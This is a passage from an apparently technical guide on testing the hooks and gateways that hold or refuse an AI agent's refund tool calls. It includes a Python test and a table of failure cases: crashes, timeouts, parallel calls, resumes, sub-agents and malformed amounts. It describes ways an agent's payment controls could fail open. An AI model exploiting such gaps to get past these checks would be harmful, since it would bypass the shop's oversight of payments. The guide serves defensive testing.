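    shop.run_scripted_turn([("issue_refund", call)])
    record = shop.decisions.only_record()
    assert shop.fake_provider.payments == []
    assert record.proposed == call
    assert record.verdict == "hold"
```

The second assertion would catch a dropped argument. Before running the other tests, the shop should check that an ordinary 60-dollar refund succeeds, because a system that can't issue any refunds would pass most of those tests.

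| Test | What to do | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Request a refund that would exceed the customer's daily limit | The provider receives nothing, the model receives a refusal result and answers the customer, and the log contains the rule |
| Hook crash | Make the check raise an error before it decides | The provider receives nothing, and the log contains a failed check, not an ordinary refusal |
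| Timeout | Make the check wait longer than its limit, then allow the refund | The model receives a refusal soon after the limit, and the late answer causes no payment |
| Parallel calls | Request two 100-dollar refunds in one turn for a customer who has already received 350 dollars that day | The provider receives exactly one payment, and each call has its own result and record |
| Resume | Restart the server while a refund is on hold, approve it, then resume the same saved state twice | The provider makes exactly one payment, for the approved amount |
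| Cancellation | Cancel the run just before the refund tool contacts the provider | No payment starts after the framework has reported the cancellation |
| Sub-agent | Have a sub-agent request a 240-dollar refund | The refund waits for a supervisor, and the record identifies the sub-agent and the call that started it |
| Unknown tool | Register a tool that has no adapter and call it | The tool doesn't run, and the log contains its name and a refusal |
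| Unusual values | Request refunds with missing, zero, negative, very large and wrongly typed amounts | Every request leaves a record, and none leads to a payment that the rules forbid |

A team with both a hook and a gateway should run the test list through each separately, since a working hook can hide a broken gateway. It should also repeat the tests after every framework upgrade, such as the LangChain upgrade that will make per-call approval the default.
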